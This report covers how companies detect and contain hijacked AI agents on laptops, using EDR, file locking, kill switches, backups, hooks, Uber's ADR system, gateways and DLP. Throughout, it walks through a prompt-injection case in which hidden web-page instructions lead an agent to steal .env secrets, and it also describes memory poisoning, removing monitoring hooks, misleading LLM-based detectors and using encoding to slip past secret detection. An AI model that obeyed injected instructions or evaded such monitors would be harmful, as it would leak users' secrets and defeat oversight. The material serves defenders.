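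The researchers built a simplified version of OpenClaw and ran it on Linux virtual machines. They sorted possible attacks by the type of file, the size of the change and the method, which could be modifying content, adding to it, deleting it or changing the file's permissions so that the agent could no longer read it. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, the agent took in malicious content from a user message, a file or a tool result, and then changed its own files. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the harmful operation directly under the agent's account, assuming an attacker had already taken control.

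The comparison set was 60 clean runs, made up of 20 tasks repeated three times each. The tasks covered coding, research, system operations and general office work. The agent changed its own files in 32 of the 60 runs. Detectors that needed training used a separate set of 176 clean runs.

Five Linux monitoring tools recorded each run. The researchers tested 16 combinations of operation and file type, and all 16 appeared in the combined record. They also compared 21 attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks, and in all 42 the record showed which file had changed and that the agent was the program that changed it.

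They then looked for a trail from the file that carried the malicious content to the file that the agent changed. Such a trail could exist in only 13 of the 21 attacks, because in the other eight the content arrived in a user message or over the network. The record contained the trail in 12 of those 13 attacks. But all 13 matching clean runs had the same kind of trail, because agents also read documents and then update their memory during normal work.

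This is good evidence, at least on Linux, against the claim that endpoint detection and response cannot see agent activity at all. The operating system exposes the information, though a commercial sensor on a busy laptop probably keeps less of it than five research tools do.

### What the detectors flagged

Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on the recordings. None is a commercial EDR product, but they use methods found in such products, including file comparison, fixed rules and models of normal behaviour.

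| Detector | What triggers it | Attack runs detected | Clean runs flagged | 95% interval for clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | One of the agent's own files differs before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 (53%) | 33–73% |
| Falco | A rule matches an operation by the agent that changes such a file | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 20–48% |
| STIDE | A program makes six system calls in an order absent from its training data | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 (97%) | 92–100% |
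| UNICORN | The pattern of links between processes and files is unusual | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 (74%) | 54–92% |
| CART | A decision tree finds the size and timing of the agent's writes suspicious | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0–13% |

AIDE falsely flagged all 32 clean runs in which the agent changed its own files and none of the 28 in which it didn't. In effect, AIDE detected changes, and it caught most attacks because most attacks involve a change. Falco also flagged only runs that contained changes. STIDE detected every attack, but it also flagged nearly every clean run, including 26 of the 28 without file changes.

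CART was much more selective, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks because it needs a write with a measurable size. The other 32 included operations such as deletions and permission changes, which it isn't designed to assess. CART detected 27% of all the attacks, including those it couldn't assess. The denominators for UNICORN are smaller because it couldn't process some of the recordings.

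A detector might do better if it had a model of what is normal for a particular job. AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, calls an agent that behaves abnormally without breaking any rule "the hardest case" (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). To address this, CrowdStrike has a feature that learns the normal behaviour of each agent and of the person behind it. Chen and colleagues tested a similar but simpler idea. They compared a single model of normal file changes, built from all the clean training runs, with separate models for each type of work. The separate models flagged 7 of the 60 clean runs, compared with 10 for the single model, and detected 20 of the 23 attacks that they could judge, compared with 19. The improvement is small, though a commercial product has far more data about each user to learn from.

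### False alerts at 70 sessions a day

These percentages are easier to judge as a daily workload. If ten developers at a company each run seven harmless agent sessions a day, and a detector raises at most one alert per session, the expected number of false alerts a day is 70 times the detector's false positive rate.

| Detector | False alerts a day | Range implied by the interval | False alerts per 1,000 clean sessions |
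|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 37 | 23–51 | 533 |
| Falco | 25 | 14–34 | 350 |
| STIDE | 68 | 64–70 | 967 |
| CART | 3 or 4 | 0–9 | 50 |

The last column matters because real attacks are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one attack for every 1,000 clean sessions. This company would face an attack about once every two weeks. AIDE would probably flag it, but the analyst would have to find it among more than 500 false alerts. CART would produce about 50 false alerts in the same period, but if the attacks resembled the mix in the experiment, it would miss nearly three out of four attacks.

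A real company's numbers could be very different, and one of the main reasons is the type of work its agents do. In the study, only 15% of clean coding sessions changed any of the agent's own files, while the operations sessions changed about two such files each on average. Since AIDE flagged every clean run that changed one of these files, a company whose agents only write code might get 10 or 11 false alerts a day from it instead of 37. Chen and colleagues chose their four types of work for contrast and don't present them as a sample of what companies do.

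The 60 clean runs also came from only 20 tasks, which is why the intervals are wide. All the runs used the simplified OpenClaw on Linux, while many employees have Windows or macOS laptops, where the monitoring tools record different things. The researchers expect the general difficulty to carry over to those systems, but not the rates. They set up AIDE and Falco to monitor only the agent's own files. A commercial product monitors the whole laptop, so it has more chances to raise false alerts, but it also has more context, and its vendor continually tunes the rules. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

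It also doesn't cover attacks such as the .env theft, which ends with a connection to an outside server. Chen and colleagues distinguish such attacks from changes to an agent's own files, because a company can forbid connections to unknown servers without stopping the agent from working. Their results therefore apply most directly to harmful actions of a kind that the agent also has legitimate reasons to take.

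### Locking the files

If detectors can't tell good changes from bad ones, a company could forbid changes altogether. Chen and colleagues tested this on the agent's main memory file by trying six ways to damage it: overwriting it, adding to it, emptying it, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it.

Making the file read-only stopped only the first three. The agent owned the file, so it could restore write permission. Giving ownership to the administrator account prevented this, but the agent could still delete or replace the file, because on Linux those rights depend on the permissions of the folder that contains it. A security team that tested only direct writes would have thought the file was safe.

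Three stronger measures blocked all six operations: a Linux setting that makes a file immutable, and AppArmor and Landlock, which restrict what a particular program can do. But they also blocked an update the operator had approved, because it came from the same account and used the same operation.

The researchers suggest a separate, trusted program that makes approved changes for the agent, or a set time when changes are allowed, but they haven't built either. They also suggest different permissions for different types of file, which seems easier to adopt. A company could lock the instructions and settings, which many agents rarely need to change, and leave the memory writable. An attacker could still poison the memory but couldn't change the instructions or settings.

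### Stopping an agent or isolating a laptop

When EDR stops an agent's process, the agent can't request any more actions. If this happens before step 5 of the .env example, the secrets never leave the laptop. If it happens between steps 6 and 8, a remote model's provider has the secrets but the attacker doesn't. After step 8, stopping the agent no longer protects the secrets, and the company has to change every password and key in the file.

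An analyst who stops an agent should also stop any MCP servers, shells or scripts it started, because these may keep running after the agent closes. An employee who doesn't know why the agent closed may also restart it.

Isolating the laptop is a broader measure. EDR products usually block every network connection except their own, which they keep open so that the analyst can continue the investigation. An agent that relies on a remote model can't then choose its next action, but one whose model runs on the laptop can keep working and could continue deleting local files. Isolation also doesn't stop an attacker from using an already stolen key on another computer. Because isolation stops the employee from working, automating it is impractical with a detector that raises dozens of false alerts a day.

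People may decide too slowly, however. According to CrowdStrike figures that Villamil cites, criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they enter, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The .env theft takes only a few tool calls after the agent reads the page, so it could easily finish before an analyst opens the alert.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch, a feature for Falcon Guardian, on 3 November 2026. According to a company press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can stop an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and the product logs each use. Shipley told Alspach that the administrator can choose a narrow target or shut down all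 AI.

The version available at launch did less. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as control over "AI model access" and a foundation for wider containment. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) explains that when an administrator uses the switch, a gateway (a server that passes an agent's requests to its model) blocks those requests. CrowdStrike said the ability to end an agent on the laptop itself would follow soon, but gave no date.

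Blocking the model is a reasonable way to stop an agent, since the agent needs a reply from the model before each new action. But it doesn't interrupt a command that is already running, such as a script halfway through deleting a folder. It also doesn't affect an agent that bypasses the gateway by connecting directly to a provider or running its model on the laptop, unless the company blocks those routes separately.

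Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments from CSO Online reproduced on Slashdot. Kaushik said that stopping an agent may not undo changes to systems, messages already sent or transactions already under way. The kill switch's value also depends on how quickly someone notices the problem, and harmful actions can be hard to tell from normal ones. It will be most useful when the harm is obvious and still continuing, for example when an agent is deleting files one after another.

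### Restoring from backup

Stopping a hijacked agent leaves any changes to its files in place. If the attacker has added an instruction to its memory, the agent may follow it again when it restarts, so the security team should check or restore these files first.

Chen and colleagues tested backups by copying the agent's files, letting one legitimate change go through, damaging the files and then restoring the copy. The backup's location mattered only when the attack also tried to destroy the backups. Only the copy stored under a separate, protected account survived such an attack, because the agent's account had permission to delete the other one. In a further test, the researchers used protected backups to restore the files exactly after each of eight different attacks.

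Backups that an agent's program keeps in the user's folders may therefore be fine for undoing a mistake, but they are a poor defence against a hijacking. A company needs copies that the employee's account can't change or delete, whether on the laptop or elsewhere.

Someone must also decide which copy to restore. A recent copy may already contain the attacker's changes, while restoring an older one discards legitimate work. In the experiment, the researchers knew when the attack had happened, and each restoration lost only the one legitimate change they had made after the backup. A company that discovers a poisoned memory weeks later may not know the date of the attack. The EDR record can help by showing when the agent changed each file, though it doesn't show which change was malicious.

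## Inspecting an agent's prompts and tool calls as it works

EDR records omit an agent's prompts and tool results, but these pass through the agent program as it works, and many agents also save them on the laptop so the user can return to an earlier session. Security software can therefore use hooks to check each prompt and tool call as it happens, or read the saved sessions afterwards. Only the first method can stop an attack in progress, but the second leaves much more time for analysis.

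### How a hook works

A hook is a point where the agent program pauses and calls an outside program. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes hooks in its account of how the ride-hailing company Uber monitors its agents. The coding tools Cursor and Claude Code introduced them in late 2025. The outside program runs as a separate process, and the agent sends it a message in JSON, a text format with named fields, and reads the answer in the same format. The outside program can observe the step, change the text or block the step.

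Security products mainly use three of these points:

- **User prompt.** The outside program receives what the user typed before the model does.
- **Before a tool call.** It receives the action that the model has requested, such as a command to run or a file to open.
- **After a tool response.** It receives the result, such as the text of a web page, before the agent continues.

If the check blocks a step, the agent program skips it and tells the user. Ordinary code in that program enforces the decision, so hidden text that takes over the model doesn't switch off the check.

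The outside program receives only what the agent passes to it. If the model calls a tool to run a script, the hook passes on the command but not the names of the files the script then opens. EDR can record some of that activity, so a company that uses hooks still needs EDR.

### Microsoft Defender's runtime protection

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has a feature called runtime protection that uses hooks. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, pisinger found the settings that connected it to GitHub Copilot CLI on a test machine. These settings cover the three points above, plus the start of a session and the moment the agent stops. At each point, the agent runs a short command that looks for a scanning program in Defender's folder and starts it, with a time limit of 12 seconds. The settings are in a part of the Windows registry that normally only an administrator can change, which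 makes them harder for an employee or a hijacked agent to remove.

The feature is off by default. In audit mode, Defender records a detection and raises an alert but lets the action continue. In block mode, it also stops the action and tells the user in the agent's window and through a Windows notification.

Microsoft recommends a rollout in four stages. A company first turns on audit mode on a few devices whose users actively use supported agents. It then reviews the alerts for one to two weeks and reports any false positives to Microsoft. After that, it extends audit mode to more devices. It switches to block mode only when the alerts have proved accurate.

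In audit mode, Defender marks every alert as informational so that analysts don't treat it as an active threat. But a real attack during the pilot would succeed, and its alert would be ranked among the least urgent in the queue, so someone should read these alerts every day.

In June 2026, the feature covered only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, on Windows devices that received beta versions of Defender's updates. By late November, Appel's *Configure AI agent runtime protection (preview) with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* listed six agents covered through hooks. The additions were the GitHub Copilot app, the code mode of Claude Desktop, and the GitHub Copilot and Claude Code extensions for VS Code.

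Shteinberg said in June that OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex would come next. Defender now covers OpenClaw, but through network inspection, which checks the traffic between an agent and its model. Defender uses this method for some agents that lack suitable hooks. Appel also lists Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop under network inspection. Codex is on neither list.

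Network inspection doesn't work with agents that use certificate pinning or HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's basic protocol. An agent with certificate pinning accepts only particular server certificates, so it rejects a program that tries to decrypt the traffic on the way. Defender also inspects only the agents on its list, so neither method covers an employee's home-made script.

Deployment has become easier since June, when companies had to turn on the feature with a script. Nair (2026), in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune*, describes a ready-made policy in Intune, Microsoft's MDM service. Network inspection still requires a script. On 17 November, Microsoft announced an extension of runtime protection for local agents on Windows (*Ignite 2026*, 2026).

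Appel still describes the feature as a public preview that requires beta updates, and advises companies to use it on only a couple of test devices. A company that follows this advice can complete the first two stages of Microsoft's rollout but not the last two. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, adds that companies using another vendor's EDR can't use the feature.

Neither Microsoft's documentation nor these guides give a detection rate or a false positive rate, so the company must rely mainly on the pilot for evidence about accuracy. The pilot will mostly measure false positives, because there may be no real attack on a few test devices in two weeks.

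### Where the checks fall in the .env theft

A hook-based product can inspect the attack seven times, once at the user's prompt and twice at each of the three tool calls.

| Moment | What the hook passes on | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | The user's question | None, because the question is harmless |
| Before step 3 | The request to fetch the page | Little, unless the page's address is already on a blocklist |
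| After step 3 | The page, including the hidden instructions | Good, because the text contains the attack itself |
| In step 5, before the agent opens the file | The request to read .env | Possible, but normal work can require the same file |
| In step 5, after the agent opens the file | The secrets | Possible, and early enough to keep them from a remote model's provider |
| Before step 8 | The request to post the secrets | Possible, and early enough to keep them from the attacker |
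| After step 8 | The reply from the attacker's server | None, because the secrets have gone |

In Microsoft's example, Defender detects the attack at the third check. If it misses the hidden instructions there, the later checks have to identify a harmful action instead. A request to read .env isn't suspicious in itself, but it's odd if the user only asked about the documentation. To detect that mismatch, a detector has to consider the prompt and the tool call together. If the model requests a single command that reads and posts the file, the check before that command is the last chance to stop the theft.

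Hooks can also help when an agent makes a mistake, because the check that runs before a tool call receives the command. A company could block deletion commands that target the live database, if the command identifies the database.

These checks slow the agent down. Tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark average 28.5 tool calls, which would mean about 58 checks per task. At half a second each, the checks would add almost half a minute. Microsoft says its scans are fast and add minimal delay, but gives no figure. A detector that needs 30 seconds to investigate each step would make the agent unusable, so detailed analysis has to happen later.

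### How Uber reads sessions afterwards

Uber's system, called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), runs on the company's MacBooks. Li and colleagues describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Once an hour, a sensor on the laptop reads the files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save their sessions. Each run takes 0.182 seconds on average.
2. The sensor links the entries into complete sessions, with the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It adds the MCP server settings and a list of installed packages, and sends everything to a central system.
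3. A language model carries out a quick triage. It looks for signs such as phrases typical of prompt injection, requests for credentials and changes to permissions. Its instructions are to pass on anything doubtful.
4. A second model investigates what triage has passed on. It can look up the source code of an MCP tool, descriptions of known attacks and the company's security policies, and it chooses which of these it needs.
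5. Human analysts review the resulting alerts.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a project-tracking service. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and makes a web request. A developer's agent might have good reasons to do either, but not when summarising a ticket. A tool that reads the prompt can therefore distinguish cases that would look the same in an EDR record.

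The descriptions of known attacks come partly from analysts and partly from a system called the Explorer, which searches for new attacks before the company deploys the detector. One agent in the Explorer invents variants of known attacks, a second tries them in an isolated environment, and a third adds the most useful ones to the collection. The Explorer scores each attack with the formula

F = ε × σ × τ^α.

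Here ε is how far the attack progresses, σ is how harmless it looks and τ is the damage it could do. The researchers set α to 1.2 to give damage extra weight. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, an obvious attack gets a low score even if it could do great harm.

The best attacks survive to produce variants for the next round. If a share ρ survives and each survivor produces μ variants, the next round has ρμ times as many attacks. The researchers keep ρμ below 1, so the number of attacks shrinks each round. For example, if 30 out of 100 attacks survive and each produces three variants, the next round has 90. Keeping ρμ below 1 guarantees that the search ends, but not that it finds the most dangerous attacks.

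### The benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested the system on ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks they built from Uber's experience, existing benchmarks and public reports of attacks. Of these tasks, 42 are malicious and cover 17 attack techniques. The other 260 are harmless, and GPT-4 wrote some of them. The tasks use 133 MCP servers. ADR used GPT-4o for triage and Claude Sonnet 4 for the investigation, so newer models might well get better results.

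The researchers also adapted three existing detectors for comparison. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines fixed rules with a small language model that classifies prompts. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares the behaviour with 301 attack patterns and sends unclear cases to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Detector | Attacks found, of 42 | Harmless tasks flagged, of 260 | Precision | Average time per task |
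|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 1.00 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 0.33 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 0.23 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 0.17 | 93.8 seconds |

ADR found two thirds of the attacks, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 80%. It caught all five attempts to get around security controls and all four attempts to disrupt operations, but only one of the five attacks that abused permissions. The permission attacks are the closest to the confused deputy problem, but five cases are too few to show how large the weakness is.

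The comparison probably favors ADR, because the same team built the detector and the benchmark, and the other three detectors weren't designed around Uber's tools and policies. The researchers also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, emails and tool results. On that test, LlamaFirewall found 37 of the 38 attacks but flagged 21 of the 55 harmless tasks. ADR found all 38 and flagged three harmless tasks, or about 5%.

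AgentDojo's attacks resemble the .env theft more than most ADR-Bench attacks do, so the result is encouraging for that case. But ADR's false positive rate rose from zero to 5% when the researchers changed the test, and it could easily change again on another company's sessions.

The researchers then removed parts of ADR to see what each contributed. Without triage, the second model investigated every task, and the share of attacks found rose from 67% to about 80%. False positives rose from zero to two, the cost rose by 29%, and the average time rose to 28.1 seconds.

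Triage settled 41% of the tasks by itself in an average of 2.3 seconds, while the others took about 30 seconds each. However, it seems to have dismissed about five attacks that the second model would have caught, even though it was instructed to forward anything doubtful.

Li and colleagues keep triage because Uber has more than 10,000 sessions a day and false alarms take a lot of work to investigate. A small company might choose to do without it. In the earlier example of 70 clean sessions a day, two false positives per 260 tasks would mean about one false alert every two days. That seems acceptable in exchange for finding more attacks, if the benchmark resembles the company's own work.

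Source code was the most useful context for ADR, which found 57% of the attacks without it and 59% without the descriptions of known attacks. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that most attacks in the benchmark broke such obvious security rules that the detector didn't need to look the rules up.

### Why half of Uber's alerts were false

Uber has used ADR for more than ten months, and the system has reached over 7,200 devices. The analysts who reviewed its alerts classed 34% as true positives, most often for exposed credentials. Another 17% were real but not malicious, mainly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The remaining 49% were false positives.

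This doesn't contradict the benchmark's zero, because the two figures have different denominators. The benchmark's false positive rate is the share of harmless tasks that ADR flags. Uber's 49% is the share of alerts that were false, and that depends heavily on how rare real incidents are. If *p* is the share of sessions with a real incident, *r* is the share of those incidents that the detector finds, and *f* is its false positive rate, then

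share of alerts that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp).

Suppose that one session in 1,000 contains a real incident and the detector finds two thirds of these incidents. If it also flags one harmless session in 1,500, half of its alerts will be false. At that rate, it would usually flag none of the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks. Attacks are also far more common in the benchmark, at about one task in seven, so fewer than 1% of its alerts there would be false.

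The incident rate in this calculation is an illustration. Li and colleagues report percentages of alerts but not the number of alerts, so readers can't calculate Uber's actual false positive rate from them. The benchmark result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.4%, or about 140 false alerts per 10,000 harmless sessions.

Uber's real sessions were also harder to judge than benchmark tasks, because they have no fixed label and may need a person to decide what happened. Many false positives came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large codebase. The researchers add that some were cautious referrals of complicated but harmless work, which an analyst then cleared.

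Half of the alerts were false, so an analyst who opens two will typically find one that describes something real. The number of alerts was a bigger problem than their accuracy, because those about credentials alone soon exceeded what the analysts could review by hand. A company without its own security testers can expect a higher share of false alerts, since about 59% would have been false without the alerts that Uber's testers caused.

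The deployment figures can't show how many attacks ADR missed, because analysts reviewed only what it flagged. Staged attacks provide some evidence. In one, an email created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions, and an agent that read the ticket collected credentials from local files and sent them to an outside address. ADR flagged the injection, the credential access and the transfer. The attack closely resembles the .env theft, but this was a single test of a publicly known attack.

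### Delay and missing records

Uber's sensor runs once an hour, so on average it collects an action 30 minutes after the agent takes it. The .env theft would be over long before then. By the time ADR detected exposed credentials, they had often already been sent outside the company, so Uber added hooks to block credentials in users' prompts.

Running the sensor more often would shorten the delay. At 0.182 seconds per run, a sensor that ran every minute would use about 11 seconds of processing time an hour. But the central system might then have to analyse unfinished sessions repeatedly, and it still couldn't block an action the agent had already taken.

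The sensor also depends on the agent keeping records in a known format, so it can't reconstruct the session of a home-made script that saves nothing. Even a supported tool's session files normally belong to the employee's account, so a hijacked agent could delete or alter them before the sensor next collects them. Hooks are less exposed to this because they send the text to the inspecting program immediately. A company that relies on session files could treat a running agent that leaves no records as a warning.

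### Detectors that are language models

ADR's models read the same hostile text as the agent they monitor, so an attacker could add a sentence telling the detector to treat the session as an approved test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to influence both stages. They keep the detector's prompts and model versions fixed, and rerun the benchmarks before changing either.

Those tests should reveal whether an update has made the detector worse, but they offer less protection against new text that an attacker writes to mislead it. David C's advice to favor safeguards that don't depend on a language model applies here too. Still, the attacker has to write text that both hijacks the agent and gets past the detector, which is harder than only hijacking the agent.

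A misled detector should also do less harm than a misled agent. The three sources that ADR's second model uses are meant to provide information, so misleading the model would likely result in a missed attack rather than a deleted database.

Fixed rules avoid this weakness. A hook that blocks every request to open .env will do so whatever text the web page contains, but it will also block legitimate work. Li and colleagues found that simple checks work well for things with a recognisable pattern, such as passwords and keys, but fail when detection depends on what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

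### When the inspecting program fails

If an inspecting program crashes or takes too long, the agent can either continue without the check (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Failing open keeps employees working but lets an attack through whenever the program is unavailable. Failing closed is safer, but a faulty update to the program could stop every developer's agent at once.

The command that pisinger found runs Defender's scanner only if the scanner's file exists. If the file is missing, the command finishes without scanning anything or telling the agent to block. The agent would presumably continue, and the user might never know that the check hadn't happened. The settings also give the 12-second limit but don't specify what happens when the time runs out, so that depends on the agent.

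A company should test this before it relies on block mode. Microsoft provides a harmless test prompt that should trigger a detection. One reader of Appel's guide commented that the prompt produced no alert even though the feature was enabled. The comment doesn't establish the cause, but it shows why checking the setting isn't enough. Repeating the test after each update to Defender or the agent would catch at least some silent failures.

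### Gateways between agent and model

A company can also inspect an agent's traffic at a gateway, like the one behind CrowdStrike's kill switch. A model gateway handles messages to and from the model, while a tool gateway handles calls to MCP servers. Both can block a message before it reaches its destination.

| Method | What it receives | When it can act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Prompts, tool calls and results | Before or after each tool call | Agents without supported hooks |
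| Session records | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls, results and the laptop's MCP settings | Up to an hour later at Uber | Agents that keep no readable records |
| Model gateway | What the agent sends to the model, and the replies | Before it passes on a message | Agents that connect by another route |
| Tool gateway | Calls to connected MCP servers, and the results | Before it passes on a call | Tools built into the agent |

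Li and colleagues consider gateways easier to implement but chose a sensor on the device. They argue that gateways require changes to the agent programs, don't work with streamed replies and receive only part of the context. Streaming is a problem because the reply arrives in small pieces, and a gateway can't judge an incomplete tool call. A gateway could hold back the pieces until the call is complete, but this would add a delay.

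The argument about missing context is stronger for tool gateways than for model gateways. A model gateway normally receives the user's prompt and earlier tool results with each request, though not the list of software on the laptop. A tool gateway may receive only the call. Li and colleagues suggest adding a field to MCP messages to carry the original prompt and the reason for the call.

In the .env theft, a model gateway could find the hidden instructions at step 4, when the agent sends the page to the model, and could catch the secrets at step 6. A tool gateway might receive nothing, because agents such as Claude Code can fetch pages, read files and run commands with their built-in tools.

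The tool gateway in Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, evaluates the actions an agent attempts before they run. This feature is in preview (Microsoft, 2026). Trent, in *Getting started configuring runtime*, notes that it covers only calls made through Microsoft's own MCP service or through tools the customer has registered with Agent 365. Agents on laptops need Defender's separate runtime protection.

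Unlike software on the laptop, a model gateway keeps records that a hijacked agent can't delete with the employee's permissions. It also works with agents that have no hooks. But it works only if the agent sends its model requests through it, and users can easily switch to another route. A gateway is therefore a good main control for approved agents that the company configures, but a poor one for agents that employees bring in without approval.

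### AI detection and response as a product category

Security vendors have begun to sell these functions as AI detection and response, often shortened to AIDR. Products typically record prompts and tool calls and offer detection and blocking. SentinelOne's agent product is in the same category, and Uber gave its own system a similar name.

CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) describes one of these products. Since July, Falcon AIDR has used Claude Code's hooks to block prompts that contain secrets or personal data and stop dangerous tool calls. It can link these events to a particular user and session in the SIEM, the central store for security logs. It also covers agents that companies build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where it checks a tool's name and inputs against company policy before the tool runs. CrowdStrike, like Microsoft, recommends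 that companies start by observing and block later.

Smaller customers have options too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* that Bitdefender has released AI Guardian, a free Mac tool meant to block prompt injection, altered MCP tools and unauthorised access to credentials.

Products in the same category can differ in how well they protect a laptop. Two may both support Claude Code, but one may be easier to turn off. To set up the Falcon hook, for example, a customer adds a block of text to Claude Code's settings file. If that file is in the employee's folder, the employee or a hijacked agent can probably remove the hook, so the company should put it in settings that only an administrator can change.

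## Data loss prevention when an agent handles the data

Falcon AIDR's check for secrets in prompts is a form of DLP. The DLP software already on many companies' laptops mainly controls actions such as uploading a file, copying it to a USB stick or printing it. An agent can send a file's contents out of the company without doing any of these things.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

DLP products combine several methods:

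- A pattern describes the form of the data, such as 16 digits in a row for a payment card number.
- A checksum tests whether a match could be genuine. The last digit of a card number depends on all the others, so this test rejects about nine in ten random numbers.
- A fingerprint is a code calculated from a known document or from pieces of it. The software calculates the same codes for an outgoing file and looks for matches.
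- A label is a tag on a file, such as "Confidential", that a person or a program has added.
- A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from examples to recognise a kind of document, such as a contract.

Access keys are harder to recognise than card numbers, because many of them are random strings without a checksum. A detector can instead combine a pattern with a measure of how varied the characters are. Suppose that a service issues keys made up of "key_" and 16 letters or digits, and that the software finds these two strings in a project:

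- key_changemechangeme
- key_q7Vt2mXc9LbR4wZk

Both fit the pattern, but the first is only a placeholder for developers to replace. The detector calculates the entropy of the last 16 characters,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character *i*. In the second string, 16 different characters each have a share of 1/16, so H is 4 bits per character. In the first, "e" appears four times and six other letters appear twice each, so

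H = (1/4 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75.

A threshold of 3.5 would flag the real key and ignore the placeholder. A random key may repeat a few characters, but it still scores about 3.6 if three characters each appear twice.

Without the pattern, the detector would also flag harmless random-looking strings, such as git commit hashes. Even with both tests, it would miss a database password like "Summer2026", which has no fixed form. Developers often keep such passwords in .env files.

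### Channels and responses

After classifying a file, the software monitors the channels through which the file could leave. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describes this monitoring in Purview, the company's family of data protection products. The channels include browser uploads, pasting into a browser, the clipboard, USB devices, network shares, printers, Bluetooth and remote desktop sessions. For most of these, a policy can record the action, block it, or block it but let the user override the block.

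The rules can be fine-grained. If a policy blocks copying from a sensitive spreadsheet, for example, the user can still paste within that spreadsheet but not into Notepad.

DLP software may miss sensitive data in a new file that it hasn't checked yet. Microsoft's just-in-time protection stops such a file from leaving until the check is complete, provided that a policy blocks that kind of transfer. This could help with agents, which can create many new files quickly, but it applies only to the channels that DLP already monitors.

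Warnings work less well when an agent is acting. They give an employee the chance to reconsider, but the employee may not know which file the agent was moving or why, and may approve the transfer just to let the work continue. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard might also dismiss the warning itself. Blocking is the safer setting for data that should never leave.

### What changes when an agent reads a file

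DLP normally checks files when someone moves them, not when someone opens them. But when an agent uses a remote model, reading a file discloses its contents to the model provider. A developer who asks an agent to fix a billing program may disclose the customer records in the program's test data without any upload that DLP would detect.

DLP rules for cloud services often rely on lists of permitted and forbidden destinations. A company that approves an agent must permit connections to the agent's model provider, but these connections are encrypted and look the same whether they carry a harmless question or payroll data. Browser-based DLP can examine text before the browser encrypts it, but a command-line agent doesn't use the browser to contact its model.

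An agent can receive data without opening a file, such as when an MCP server queries a customer database and passes the records directly to it. Nightfall, a DLP vendor that competes with Microsoft, points out that when the agent and the server both run on the laptop, their exchange never passes through a network inspection point. If the model is remote, the agent then sends the records over the network, but as part of a longer message to the model provider.

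Agents also transform data. A model can summarise a confidential contract in different words, and the summary may not match any detection pattern or the original's fingerprint. A trained classifier might still recognise it, but a one-sentence summary contains little text to classify.

Simple encoding can defeat the key detector too. In Base64, a common way to write data as plain characters, the key in the earlier example begins "a2V5X3E3" instead of "key_". The characters still look random, but the pattern no longer matches. A detector could decode Base64 before checking, but an attacker could instead tell the agent to put a space between the characters or reverse their order.

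Because each request to the model repeats the earlier conversation, a secret that enters the context early in a session can leave the laptop dozens of times. A detector should count the repeats as one incident. If it blocks every request that contains the secret, the user can't continue until they remove the secret from the conversation or start a new session.

### Where DLP could stop the .env theft

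DLP has three chances to intervene in the .env theft.

| Step | What DLP could do | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 5: the agent opens .env | Refuse access to the file | The agent on a list of restricted programs, and the file classified as sensitive |
| 6: the agent sends the secrets to the model | Recognise the secrets in the text | A hook on tool results, or a gateway that can read the traffic |
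| 8: the agent posts the secrets | Block the transfer | Monitoring of the program that sends them |

Stopping the agent at step 5 is the best outcome, because neither the provider nor the attacker receives anything. Purview can detect when a program on its restricted list tries to open a protected file, but the program is hard to identify. If the agent reads the file with a shell command, the program that opens it may be the shell. Restricting python.exe would cover a home-made agent but also interfere with every other Python program on the laptop.

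The file must also be a type that DLP monitors. A March 2026 version of Microsoft's guide listed .txt, .json and .config among the types that policies could monitor on Windows, but not .env or .py, which is used for Python programs. Armor, a security company, says more than 110 types are supported, about twice as many as that version listed, so its list may be out of date. Endpoint DLP has also excluded some Windows folders, including AppData, where many applications keep their settings. Microsoft (2026) plans to start covering transfers from these folders in mid-December.

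Microsoft's description of upload monitoring refers to browsers, so the monitoring doesn't seem to cover a direct post from a command-line agent at step 8. Hoitingh (2026) reports in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* that Microsoft is expanding DLP to FTP and SFTP, two common ways to transfer files, but an attacker who receives data through an ordinary web request wouldn't need either.
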